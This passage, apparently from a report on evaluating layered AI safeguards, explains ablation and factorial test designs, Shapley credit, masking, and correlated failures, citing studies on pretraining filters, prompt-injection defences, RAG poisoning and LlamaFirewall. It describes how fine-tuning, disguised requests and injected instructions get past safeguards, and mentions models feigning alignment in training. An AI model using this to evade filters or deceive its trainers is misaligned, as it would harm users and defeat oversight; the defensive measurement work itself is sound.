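The *System Card* from September 2026 has a similar ambiguity. Anthropic writes that the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards" and, in the next paragraph, that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", but the executive summary says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1. The two models have identical weights, so both have the refusal training behind the 94.67% figure.

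These descriptions make sense if they refer to three configurations:

- The helpful-only version has neither filters nor, apart from the occasional leftover, trained refusals.
- Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic tested it for hacking skill has trained refusals but no filters.
- Mythos 5.1 as vetted customers receive it has trained refusals and a relaxed set of filters.

How much the wording matters depends on the test. In one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, so refusal training can't have lowered its score much. In biology, refusals were common enough that Anthropic switched to the helpful-only version for several tests. The card is also inconsistent about which version was tested. Its summary of risk findings states that all the evaluations in that section used the final Mythos 5.1, but its description of the biology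 tests attributes several scores to the earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic could have avoided the confusion by stating for each score whether refusal training, the system prompt and the filters were present.

### A safeguard inside the base model

All four baselines keep the developer's pretraining unchanged, so they cannot reveal a safeguard applied at that stage. *Deep Ignorance* tested such a safeguard by removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model would never learn their contents.

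O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by commercial standards. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), in a long main stage and a short final stage richer in scientific and instructional material. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers first checked each document against a list of 6,178 terms common in research relevant to biological weapons. The strong filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless, so only 4.96%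 of documents in that stage were removed.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology counterpart of the multiple-choice chemistry set WMDP-Chem. Models can do well on such questions without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a test using the probability method described above, in which the model never saw the options side by side.

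| Training data | Multiple-choice questions | Options scored separately | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier review in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Classifier review in the main stage only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

When the model saw each option separately, every filter brought its score close to random guessing. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, the strong filter removed only about two-fifths of the model's margin above chance. Some of the remaining margin may be skill at taking tests, since the strongly filtered model still scored 49% on the questions that the other models had answered from the options alone. General performance hardly changed, and every version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed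 for training.

The filtered models might have scored lower because the filter had also removed multiple-choice questions, making the format less familiar. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, excluding those with the flagged terms. Both improved by about two percentage points, and the gap between them stayed at just under ten points, so the filtered model's lower score probably reflects missing knowledge. This check is useful for any comparison involving base models because it separates a model's knowledge from its ability to handle the test format.

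The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining. Developers train the model to scramble its internal processing of text on a forbidden subject while leaving other subjects alone. The two safeguards performed similarly in ordinary tests, though circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering did slightly better when the model saw the options separately. A model with both was more resistant than a model with only one when testers put worked examples in the prompt or interfered with its internal activations.

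The differences were larger under further training. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, even though the articles had nothing to do with weapons. The filtered models' scores did not change. When the researchers trained the filtered models on biology papers of the kind the filter was designed to remove, the models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. The researchers reported that this was more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

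They don't claim that this is enough. Someone who can run a hundred training steps could probably run many more, and they expect good training material to be harder to obtain. Creating WMDP's datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000. Other attacks might also recover the knowledge more efficiently.

Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. When the researchers combined further training with abstracts in the prompt, every safeguard failed.

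An open-weight model that can search the web may recover some of the information that filtering removed, although a person who can find that information online may not need the model. A provider that serves a model through an API could use this ability by keeping the dangerous material in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users.

The result applies to knowledge and may not extend to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs specific documents to learn a specialised scientific fact but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost any text. They tested only small models without instruction training, so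 how the method would work in a large commercial assistant is uncertain.

A base model trained on filtered data already contains a safeguard, so comparing it with the finished product misses the filter's effect. Starting from a helpful-only model built on it has the same problem, because removing refusals doesn't restore information that was never in the model. To measure the filter, testers need a second model of the same design trained on the unfiltered data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues could afford to train such pairs at their scale, under a computing contract worth $476,000 for all their pretraining runs. A commercial developer would have to repeat a far more expensive run. When the paper appeared, several commercial developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but none had published precise details of what they removed, how much, or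 how they evaluated the result.

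## Measuring what each layer adds

After choosing a baseline, testers must decide which configurations to run between it and the finished product. The choice affects the results because layers overlap. An input filter may stop many requests that the model would have refused anyway, so its measured contribution depends on which other layers are on during the test.

An invented three-layer system shows how large the effect can be. Its layers are refusal training (A, for alignment), an input filter (I) and an output filter (O). Testers use a helpful-only model to leave out alignment. They send the same harmful requests to all eight combinations of layers and record the harmful-output rate for each.

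| Filters running | Helpful-only model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| Input filter | 40% | 16% |
| Output filter | 24% | 10% |
| Both | 14% | 8% |

The three layers together lower the rate by 72 percentage points, from 80% to 8%. How much of that drop testers attribute to each layer depends on which of the eight cells they measure.

### Four designs

| Design | Configurations for k layers | With 3 layers | With 5 layers | What it measures |
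|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one layer at a time | k + 1 | 4 | 6 | Each layer's effect, given the layers added before it |
| Remove one layer from the full stack | k + 1 | 4 | 6 | Each layer's effect, given all the others |
| Test every combination | 2^k | 8 | 32 | Each layer's effect in every context, and all interactions |
| Test a chosen fraction | Often half of 2^k, or fewer | 4 | 16 | Average effects, if certain interactions are small |

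Suppose testers start with the helpful-only model and add alignment, then the input filter, then the output filter. The rate falls from 80% to 20%, then 16%, then 8%, so alignment appears to contribute 60 points, the input filter 4 and the output filter 8. If they add the layers in the opposite order, the output filter contributes 56 points, the input filter 10 and alignment only 6. Both sets of figures are correct and add up to 72, but a developer who publishes only the first can make alignment look ten times as valuable as it does in the second. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tests an AI research assistant this way, scoring it again after each guard is added.

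Testers can also start with the full product and remove one layer at a time. The rate rises from 8% to 14% without alignment, to 10% without the input filter, and to 16% without the output filter. These increases add up to only 16 points because the remaining layers stop most of what the missing one would have stopped. They don't predict what happens if two layers fail together. Removing both alignment and the output filter raises the rate to 40%, an increase of 32 points, compared with 14 points for the two separate increases combined.

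*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which none of 5,000 attacks caused a leak with all defences in place. Without the output filter, 23 did, or about 0.5%. The output filter alone also allowed no leaks, so removing any other defence would probably have caused none, even if that defence stopped many attacks when the filter was missing. *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (2026) similarly removes a pattern-matching input filter and keeps the rest of the stack.

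Testing every combination of layers, called a full factorial design, measures each layer's effect with every combination of the others. In the example, alignment lowers the rate by 60 points on its own, 24 alongside the input filter, 14 alongside the output filter and 6 alongside both. The number of runs doubles with each added layer, reaching 128 for seven layers, but each run provides information about every layer. According to *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, factorial trials of therapy components often need substantially fewer participants than separate trials to measure the components equally well.

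Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, tested all eight combinations of three layers on chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. One layer screens the user's message, another keeps retrieved documents from overriding the operator's instructions, and the last checks the answer. Averaged over three models, attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time with no layers and 11.3% with all three. Used alone, screening lowered the rate by 27.2 points and the document layer lowered it by 19.6. But removing the document layer from the full system raised the rate by 15.4 points, while removing screening raised it by 11.1. An operator installing just one of these two layers should therefore choose screening, while one already using all three has more reason to keep the document layer than screening.

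A complete table also helps readers spot problems. The full system wrongly stopped 4.8% of harmless queries, while screening alone stopped 5.1%. If screening had behaved the same way in both runs, the full system would have stopped at least 5.1%. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the document layer reduces the number of attacks reaching the last check, but that can't explain a lower error rate on harmless queries. Either the layers changed each other's behaviour in some other way or the runs weren't fully comparable.

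Adding a layer can also make results worse. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested three defensive layers on a system that answers questions about UK building rules, after an attacker had planted false documents in its database. The score was the share of questions the system answered correctly, with refusals counted as wrong. A layer that excludes documents missing from an approved list raised the score by 43.5 points on its own, but by only 9.7 points when both other layers were on. A layer that checks answers against their cited sources lowered the score by 37.5 to 67.6 points in every combination, because it withheld so many answers. The third layer, which checks facts in the system's knowledge graph, changed the score by less than 3 points either way. These changes could easily be noise, since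 the undefended system's score varied by about 8 points across three repeats.

Even a complete table applies only to the model tested. *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents running simulated control rooms, found that one set of guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 points with GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same setting. One suggested explanation is that the Claude model more often expressed harmful actions in loose prose, which the guardrails couldn't classify. That could explain why the guardrails didn't help, but not why attacks succeeded more often with them.

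Testing only a fraction of the combinations saves runs, but the results can be badly misleading when layers interact. *The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments* advises using such designs only when interactions are negligible compared with the average effects. In the invented example, testers might choose four of the eight cells: each layer alone and all three together. To estimate the input filter's average effect, they would compare the two cells that include it (40% and 8%, averaging 24%) with the two that don't (20% and 24%, averaging 22%). The filter would appear to raise the harmful-output rate by 2 points, when it actually lowers the rate in every context, by 40, 4, 10 and 2 points, or 14 on average.

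This happens because those four cells can't separate the filter's effect from the interaction between alignment and the output filter, a problem statisticians call aliasing. The other four cells have the same problem in the opposite direction, so the filter appears to add 30 points. Repeating the runs would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't correct them.

With five layers, testing half of the combinations is more reasonable. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes to a small language model's design and training. This selection separated the effects of single changes and pairs from each other, but it mixed each single effect with a four-way interaction and each pair effect with a three-way one. One change, an extra gate in the model's attention layers, helped when added to the plain baseline but made almost no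 difference on average across the selected combinations.

Sengupta's selection included the model with all five changes but not the one with none. With five layers, any half chosen this way contains either the full stack or the unprotected model, but not both. A safeguard team would want both, so it should plan at least one extra run. It could also add the configurations with one layer missing, which matter most if a layer fails.

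### Cells that testers can't fill, and what "off" means

Some testers can't measure every cell. Outside testers rarely have a helpful-only model, and customers usually can't turn off a provider's filters, so a customer testing the invented product might be able to measure only the 8% cell. Account rules and monitoring are also hard to include in a laboratory test.

Other combinations make little sense because one layer relies on another. Fallback does nothing unless a filter flags a request. In the chatbot that Ahmed and colleagues built, the final check uses a warning that the input screening passes on, so testers can't remove the screening without also changing the final check, even though a diagram of the system shows the two layers as separate rows.

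The meaning of "off" is also unclear when a layer receives only some of the traffic. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined BARBICAN, a system developed in their research group that checks an AI agent's tool calls for prompt injections. Its earlier stages deal with the clear cases and pass borderline ones to a classifier. In a test with 25,000 prompts, the classifier received 7,453. The researchers wanted to know how many of the system's final decisions would change without it, and found that the answer depended on what happened to those 7,453 prompts:

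- If the system treated them as allowed, subject to its later checks, 674 decisions changed.
- If it left them unresolved, in which case its default was to block most of them, 135 changed.
- If it used its own procedure for an unavailable classifier, which treats every borderline prompt as malicious, 12 changed.

The classifier's apparent contribution therefore varies by a factor of 56. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend also keeping the stage in place and fixing its answer, a method they call substitution. Making the classifier always answer "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, and making it always answer "benign" changed 140, all for the worse. Its answers could therefore affect at most 152 of the 25,000 decisions, however accurate it was. The classifier contributed little mainly because of where it sat in the system. Replacing it with a much stronger one changed only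 16 decisions, while putting the same classifier in an earlier stage changed 1,015.

For a simple filter that sees every request and can only block, switching it off is the same as making it approve everything, so the problem doesn't arise. The problem also largely disappeared in a simulation that the researchers built from public classifiers. There, the borderline traffic was a fairly even mix of attacks and harmless prompts, and the classifier's approvals usually took effect. Their detailed evidence comes from one system, but incomplete reporting seems more widespread. Of the 19 layered defences they surveyed, 16 had been tested by removing or isolating parts to measure their contributions, and only one came with a clear account of what happened to the traffic of a removed stage. They ask other researchers to report this, the mix of traffic reaching the stage, and how much of that traffic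 the stage could release.

### Averaging over every order

When a full table is available, testers can avoid choosing an order for adding the layers by averaging each layer's marginal contribution over all possible orders (six for three layers). This average is the layer's Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

| Order of adding | Alignment | Input filter | Output filter |
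|---|---|---|---|
| A, I, O | 60 | 4 | 8 |
| A, O, I | 60 | 2 | 10 |
| I, A, O | 24 | 40 | 8 |
| I, O, A | 6 | 40 | 26 |
| O, A, I | 14 | 2 | 56 |
| O, I, A | 6 | 10 | 56 |
| Average | 28.3 | 16.3 | 27.3 |

Alignment's six contributions add up to 170 points, an average of 28.3. The filters' contributions add up to 98 and 164 points, averaging 16.3 and 27.3. Before rounding, the three averages add up to 72 points, the full reduction.

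With more layers it is quicker to group the orders by which layers come before the one of interest. If S is that set of earlier layers, |S| is its size and r is the harmful-output rate, the Shapley value of layer i among k layers is:

φ(i) = the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of [|S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! ÷ k!] × [r(S) − r(S with i added)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the layers in S come before i. With three layers, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one other layer, and 1/3 when S contains both others. For alignment, this again gives 60/3 + 24/6 + 14/6 + 6/3 = 28.3.

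*Compositional RL* (2026) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable members must get equal shares, a member that never changes the outcome must get nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share must equal the sum of its shares in the separate games. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculated exact Shapley values for five components of AI agents by testing all 32 combinations. It found 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one, the opposite of diminishing returns, so adding whichever component helped most at each step was an unreliable way to build a system.

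The Shapley value is useful for summarising how much each layer contributed to a total reduction when no order of adding the layers is more natural than another. It can also help a company that plans to use a layer in many products and doesn't yet know what other layers those products will have. Even then, the formula's weights may not match the combinations of layers in those products. A third of the weight goes to the effect of adding the layer to an unprotected system, which few companies would release. That comparison accounts for 20 of alignment's 28.3 points and 13.3 of the input filter's 16.3.

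A company deciding whether to drop the input filter from its product needs the remove-one figure. The filter's Shapley value is 16.3 points, but dropping it would raise the harmful-output rate by only 2 points. That increase may be acceptable if the filter is slow or blocks many legitimate requests. The company should also check what would happen if another layer failed. If alignment failed, the harmful-output rate would be 24% without the input filter and 14% with it, so the filter lowers the rate by 10 points as a backup.

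### Percentage points, ratios and log-odds

The contributions so far are in percentage points. Testers can also divide one rate by the other, or compare odds. The odds are the chance that an answer is harmful divided by the chance that it isn't, so a rate of 80% is odds of 4 and 20% is odds of 0.25. Statisticians often take the natural logarithm of the odds so that effects add instead of multiplying. The table shows the effect of adding the output filter on each scale.

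| Layers already present | Harmful-output rate | Change in points | Ratio of rates | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% to 24% | −56 | 0.30 | −2.54 |
| Input filter | 40% to 14% | −26 | 0.35 | −1.41 |
| Alignment | 20% to 10% | −10 | 0.50 | −0.81 |
| Alignment and input filter | 16% to 8% | −8 | 0.50 | −0.78 |

The output filter lowers the rate of harmful answers by seven times as many percentage points in an unprotected system as in one that has both other layers. The proportional reductions are much closer, at 70% in the unprotected system and 50% in the other.

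Whether two layers interact can depend on the scale. When alignment is present, the output filter halves the rate with or without the input filter, so the two filters don't interact on the ratio scale. They do interact in points, because the output filter removes 10 points in one case and 8 in the other. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the ratio scale or both. A claim that two layers work independently is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

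To measure an interaction, testers compare the observed result of using two layers together with the result they would expect from each layer's separate effect. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives formulas for all three scales. For alignment and the input filter, adding the separate reductions predicts a rate of 80 − 60 − 40 = −20%, which is impossible. Multiplying the ratios predicts 10%, the rate expected if each layer let through a fixed share of harmful requests regardless of the other. Adding the changes in log-odds predicts 4%. The observed rate is 16%, higher than all three predictions, so the two layers overlap on every scale.

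Results from real systems can be less consistent. Ahmed and colleagues state that the combined effect of their three layers exceeds the sum of the individual contributions, but this holds only for ratios. Multiplying the ratios gives an expected attack success rate of 17.3%, and the observed rate is lower, at 11.3%. In percentage points, the layers' separate reductions add up to 79.6, but together the layers achieve 60.1. On the log-odds scale, the expected rate is 7.9%, so the combination again does worse than expected.

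Percentage points are best for estimating how many more harmful answers would reach users if a layer were removed. Ratios make it easier to compare a filter across products whose models comply at different rates. Log-odds suit statistical models because the predictions stay between 0% and 100%, and the size of an effect is the same whether testers count harmful answers or harmless ones. Publishing the rate for every configuration lets readers calculate all three.

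### When one layer hides another

An output filter can catch only the harmful answers that a model writes. If the model refuses almost every harmful request, the test reveals little about the filter, a problem known as masking. In the invented example, 1,000 harmful requests would produce 800 harmful answers for the filter to judge with the helpful-only model and 200 with the aligned one. A model that complied with 1% of requests would produce only 10.

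For *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the filters of three cloud platforms in early 2025, using the same underlying model on each. It sent 123 malicious prompts that had previously worked as jailbreaks. The output filters caught two harmful responses on one platform, one on another and none on the third. Unit 42 points out that the model had often refused by itself, which left the filters nothing to catch. Without knowing how many harmful answers the model wrote, readers can't tell whether a filter missed them or had few to catch.

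A model's refusals can also hide the failure of a filter placed in front of it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted blocks and refusals separately in stored transcripts. Their filters replaced the model's response with a fixed message, so an exact text search found every block without any new runs. In one test, the harmful requests arrived in a form that a text-only filter can't read. A system with a text-only filter refused 91 of 100 requests, even though the filter had blocked none of the 100. A system with a filter that could read the requests refused all 100, of which the filter had blocked 99.

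The filters differed clearly in their effect on a model that tended to answer. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a filter, 2% with the filter that could read the requests, and 59% and 61% with two text-only filters.

One filter accounted for 0% of all refusals when it couldn't read the request, 41–45% when it read the attacker's disguised message, and 99% when testers gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which a real filter would never see. These shares can overstate what the filter adds to the model's own refusals, because the filter acts first and gets credit for requests the model would also have stopped. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that block rates don't directly measure prevented harm, since a blocked prompt might not have produced anything harmful if it had reached the model.

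To test an output filter properly, developers can run it on answers from a helpful-only model or on a saved collection of harmful answers. This shows how well the filter would work if the model's refusals failed. It doesn't show how much the filter adds to the product, because an aligned model's harmful answers may be unusual. In the invented example, the filter catches 56 of every 80 harmful answers from the helpful-only model, or 70%, but only 10 of every 20 from the aligned model, or 50%. A developer who applied the 70% to the aligned model would predict a harmful answer rate of 6% after filtering instead of 10%.

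### Observation-only mode

In observation-only mode, a filter records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing, so one run gives results both with and without the filter. The model's full set of answers shows what happens without it, and discarding the flagged answers shows what would happen with it.

This mode saves more runs when there are several filters. Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests to the aligned model with both filters in this mode, and 20 get harmful answers. Of these 20, the input filter flags 4 and the output filter flags 10, including 2 that the input filter also flags. Discarding the flagged cases leaves 16 with the input filter, 10 with the output filter and 8 with both, which completes the aligned model's column in the table. Repeating this with the helpful-only model completes the other column, so two runs fill all eight cells. Separate runs would also make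 the filters harder to compare, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

The method works only if the filters do nothing but block and each filter's verdict doesn't depend on another's. If a filter rewrites answers or sends requests to a fallback model, testers need to run that step to see its result. On live traffic, observation-only mode would let harmful answers reach users, so it is safer in internal tests or for trying out a new filter while the existing ones keep blocking.

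In a multi-turn conversation, a block would have changed what came next. The user might have given up, rephrased the request or opened a new account. The model's fourth answer might also build on its second, which a working filter would have withheld. The log doesn't capture these effects because the conversation continued as if the filter were absent.

Suppose 30 of 100 test conversations end in a harmful answer, and the filter flagged an earlier turn in 18 of them. Based on this log alone, the rate with the filter on could be anywhere from 12%, if every block would have ended the attempt, to 30%, if every blocked user would have rephrased and succeeded anyway. The same problem affects agents, since a blocked action changes what the agent does next.

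Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş state a similar restriction in their analysis of BARBICAN. Their limit on what a stage can change assumes that a decision about one input doesn't affect how the system routes or judges later ones. They also ran every configuration live instead of recalculating results from stored decisions, because stored decisions would have fixed a part of the system whose reaction they wanted to observe.

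For longer conversations, testers can use the log up to the first turn that the filter would have blocked, since both configurations behave identically until then. From that point, they need to rerun the conversation with blocking turned on and let the user or simulated attacker respond to the block.

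## Whether layers fail on the same requests

Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss 1% only if their failures are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that the chance of an attack getting past every layer is the product of the layers' separate miss rates, provided that the layers fail independently.

How much protection extra layers add depends heavily on whether they fail independently, as Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same cases, they would all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten would add no protection.

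### Conditional failure rates

Two layers fail independently if one is equally likely to miss a harmful request whether or not the other missed it. Testers can check this by measuring a layer's conditional failure rate, the share of harmful requests it misses among those the other layers missed. If the layers fail independently, this rate equals the layer's miss rate across all harmful requests.

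The chance that three layers all miss a request is always:

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed) × P(third misses, given that both others missed)

Multiplying the layers' standalone miss rates can understate the harmful-output rate. In the invented three-layer system, the helpful-only model answers 80% of harmful requests, and alignment, the input filter and the output filter, each used alone, let through 25%, 50% and 30% of those answers. The measured harmful-output rate is 8%, but multiplying these figures gives only 3% (0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.30). The input filter lets through 50% of harmful requests alone but 80% of those that get past alignment, and the output filter lets through 30% alone but 50% of what gets past both other layers. With these conditional rates, the product is 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 8%.

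### Why separately built safeguards fail together

Safety engineers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, an image the psychologist James Reason proposed to explain accidents in complex systems. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in Reason's model as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance.

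But some causes can leave the same gap in several layers. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains that Reason distinguished the errors of frontline workers from latent failures, such as poor management decisions and flawed designs. For example, a developer might write one policy on dangerous chemistry and use it to train the model's refusals and both filters. If the policy leaves out a class of toxins, all three layers will probably let through questions about those toxins.

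Software engineers studied a similar problem in the 1980s. Some safety-critical systems ran several programs that different people had written for the same job, on the assumption that the programs would rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

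Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. However, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs, so joint failures were about ten times as common as expected. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

The overlap was extreme for some pairs. A program from the University of California at Irvine failed on less than 0.1% of inputs overall, but it failed on all 323 inputs where one program from the University of Virginia failed. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

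The students made the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

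Supporters of the multi-program method disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper covered one small application and concluded only that the gain from running several programs may be smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently. It did not claim that the method is useless.

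Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors work entirely separately. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programmers one might have hired whose program would fail on input x. If two programs come from this population at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x) squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

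chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the predicted value if the programs fail independently. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, and the programs fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

The same reasoning applies to two filters of the same type. Suppose that 80% of harmful requests are easy to recognise and each filter misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each filter misses 30% of those. Each filter then misses 10% overall. If the filters fail independently within each group, both miss 0.25% of the easy requests (0.05 × 0.05) and 9% of the hard ones (0.30 × 0.30). That is 2% of all requests, twice the 1% predicted by assuming independence across all requests. A third filter of the same type would lower the rate to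 0.55%, more than five times the predicted 0.1%. The excess over these predictions comes entirely from mixing easy and hard requests.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that the same inputs are hard for both programs, which may not be true of safeguards that work in different ways. Suppose the second filter catches all the hard requests but misses 12.5% of the easy ones. It still misses 10% overall, but only 0.5% of requests (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.125) get past both filters, fewer than if the filters failed independently. A developer choosing a second layer therefore has good reason to look for one that fails on different requests from the first.

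Testers can seldom prove that layers fail independently when failures are rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Strong safeguards pose the same problem. If two filters each miss one harmful request in 1,000 and their failures are independent, one in a million will get past both. Testers would need several million harmful requests to check this directly.

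### Shared weaknesses in safety training

Dung and Mai asked whether the techniques for training AI models to behave safely have the same weaknesses. They considered seven techniques and seven conditions that might make a technique fail, and reasoned through each combination. Three of the techniques shared almost all of their weaknesses:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer
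- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another AI model supplies the ratings
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

All three could fail if AI capabilities advanced very far or in sudden jumps, if a model learned early to feign good behaviour during training, if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it, or if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. None of them would prevent emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.

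Some other techniques have fewer causes of failure in common. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Dung and Mai think debate could expose a model that feigns good behaviour, whereas representation engineering might fail on such a model. Of the seven conditions, only the failure of good behaviour to carry over to new situations clearly threatens both techniques.

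Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. It gives no failure rates, and two techniques that share a weakness in theory might still fail on different requests. It concerns catastrophic risks from very capable AI systems and leaves out monitoring. It matters for layered testing mainly because a configuration matrix usually treats all of a model's safety training as one layer. A developer that trains a model with both human and AI feedback shouldn't count them as two independent protections, and testers can't measure how much the two methods' failures overlap without training extra versions of the model.

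Dung and Mai suggest that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares weaknesses with existing techniques. Suppose, for example, that an existing layer misses 10% of harmful requests. If a new layer misses only 5% of all harmful requests but 40% of those the existing layer misses, the two together miss 4%. If the new layer instead misses 20% of all harmful requests, but independently of the existing layer, the two together miss 2%.

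### A two-by-two test of LlamaFirewall

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, tested two safeguards for AI agents separately and together. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products and has released it as open source. The first safeguard, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that looks for typical jailbreak phrases in the user's messages and in any material the agent retrieves. The second, AlignmentCheck, uses a much larger language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for.

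The researchers used stored records from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks for AI agents. Ten models had attempted the tasks twice, once normally and once with malicious instructions hidden in the material they retrieved. The researchers counted a successful attack as stopped if a safeguard flagged the record of it. They counted a completed task as failed if a safeguard flagged its record even though the record was harmless.

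| Safeguards running | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

Alone, PromptGuard 2 let through 42.7% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (7.53 ÷ 17.63), and AlignmentCheck let through 16.4%. If the two had failed independently, 1.23% of attacks would have succeeded with both running (17.63% × 0.427 × 0.164). The actual rate was 1.75%, about 40% higher. If PromptGuard 2 had missed everything that AlignmentCheck missed, the rate would have been 2.89%. Their failures therefore overlapped only partly. PromptGuard 2 missed about 61% of the attacks that AlignmentCheck missed, compared with 42.7% of all attacks that would have succeeded with neither running.

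Using PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together can still be worthwhile. Adding PromptGuard 2 to AlignmentCheck stopped about two-fifths of the remaining attacks and lowered task completion by only 0.4 percentage points. Adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard 2 stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks but lowered task completion by 4.3 points. AlignmentCheck also takes much longer to run than PromptGuard 2.

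Some of the overlap may come from combining the results of ten models. If some models' records are harder for both safeguards to judge, the safeguards will tend to miss the same attacks, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies. The test also used only one type of attack, a limitation Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that PromptGuard 2 alone may not be enough against more varied attacks, so the miss rates and the overlap could both differ in practice.

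### Similar and different kinds of layer

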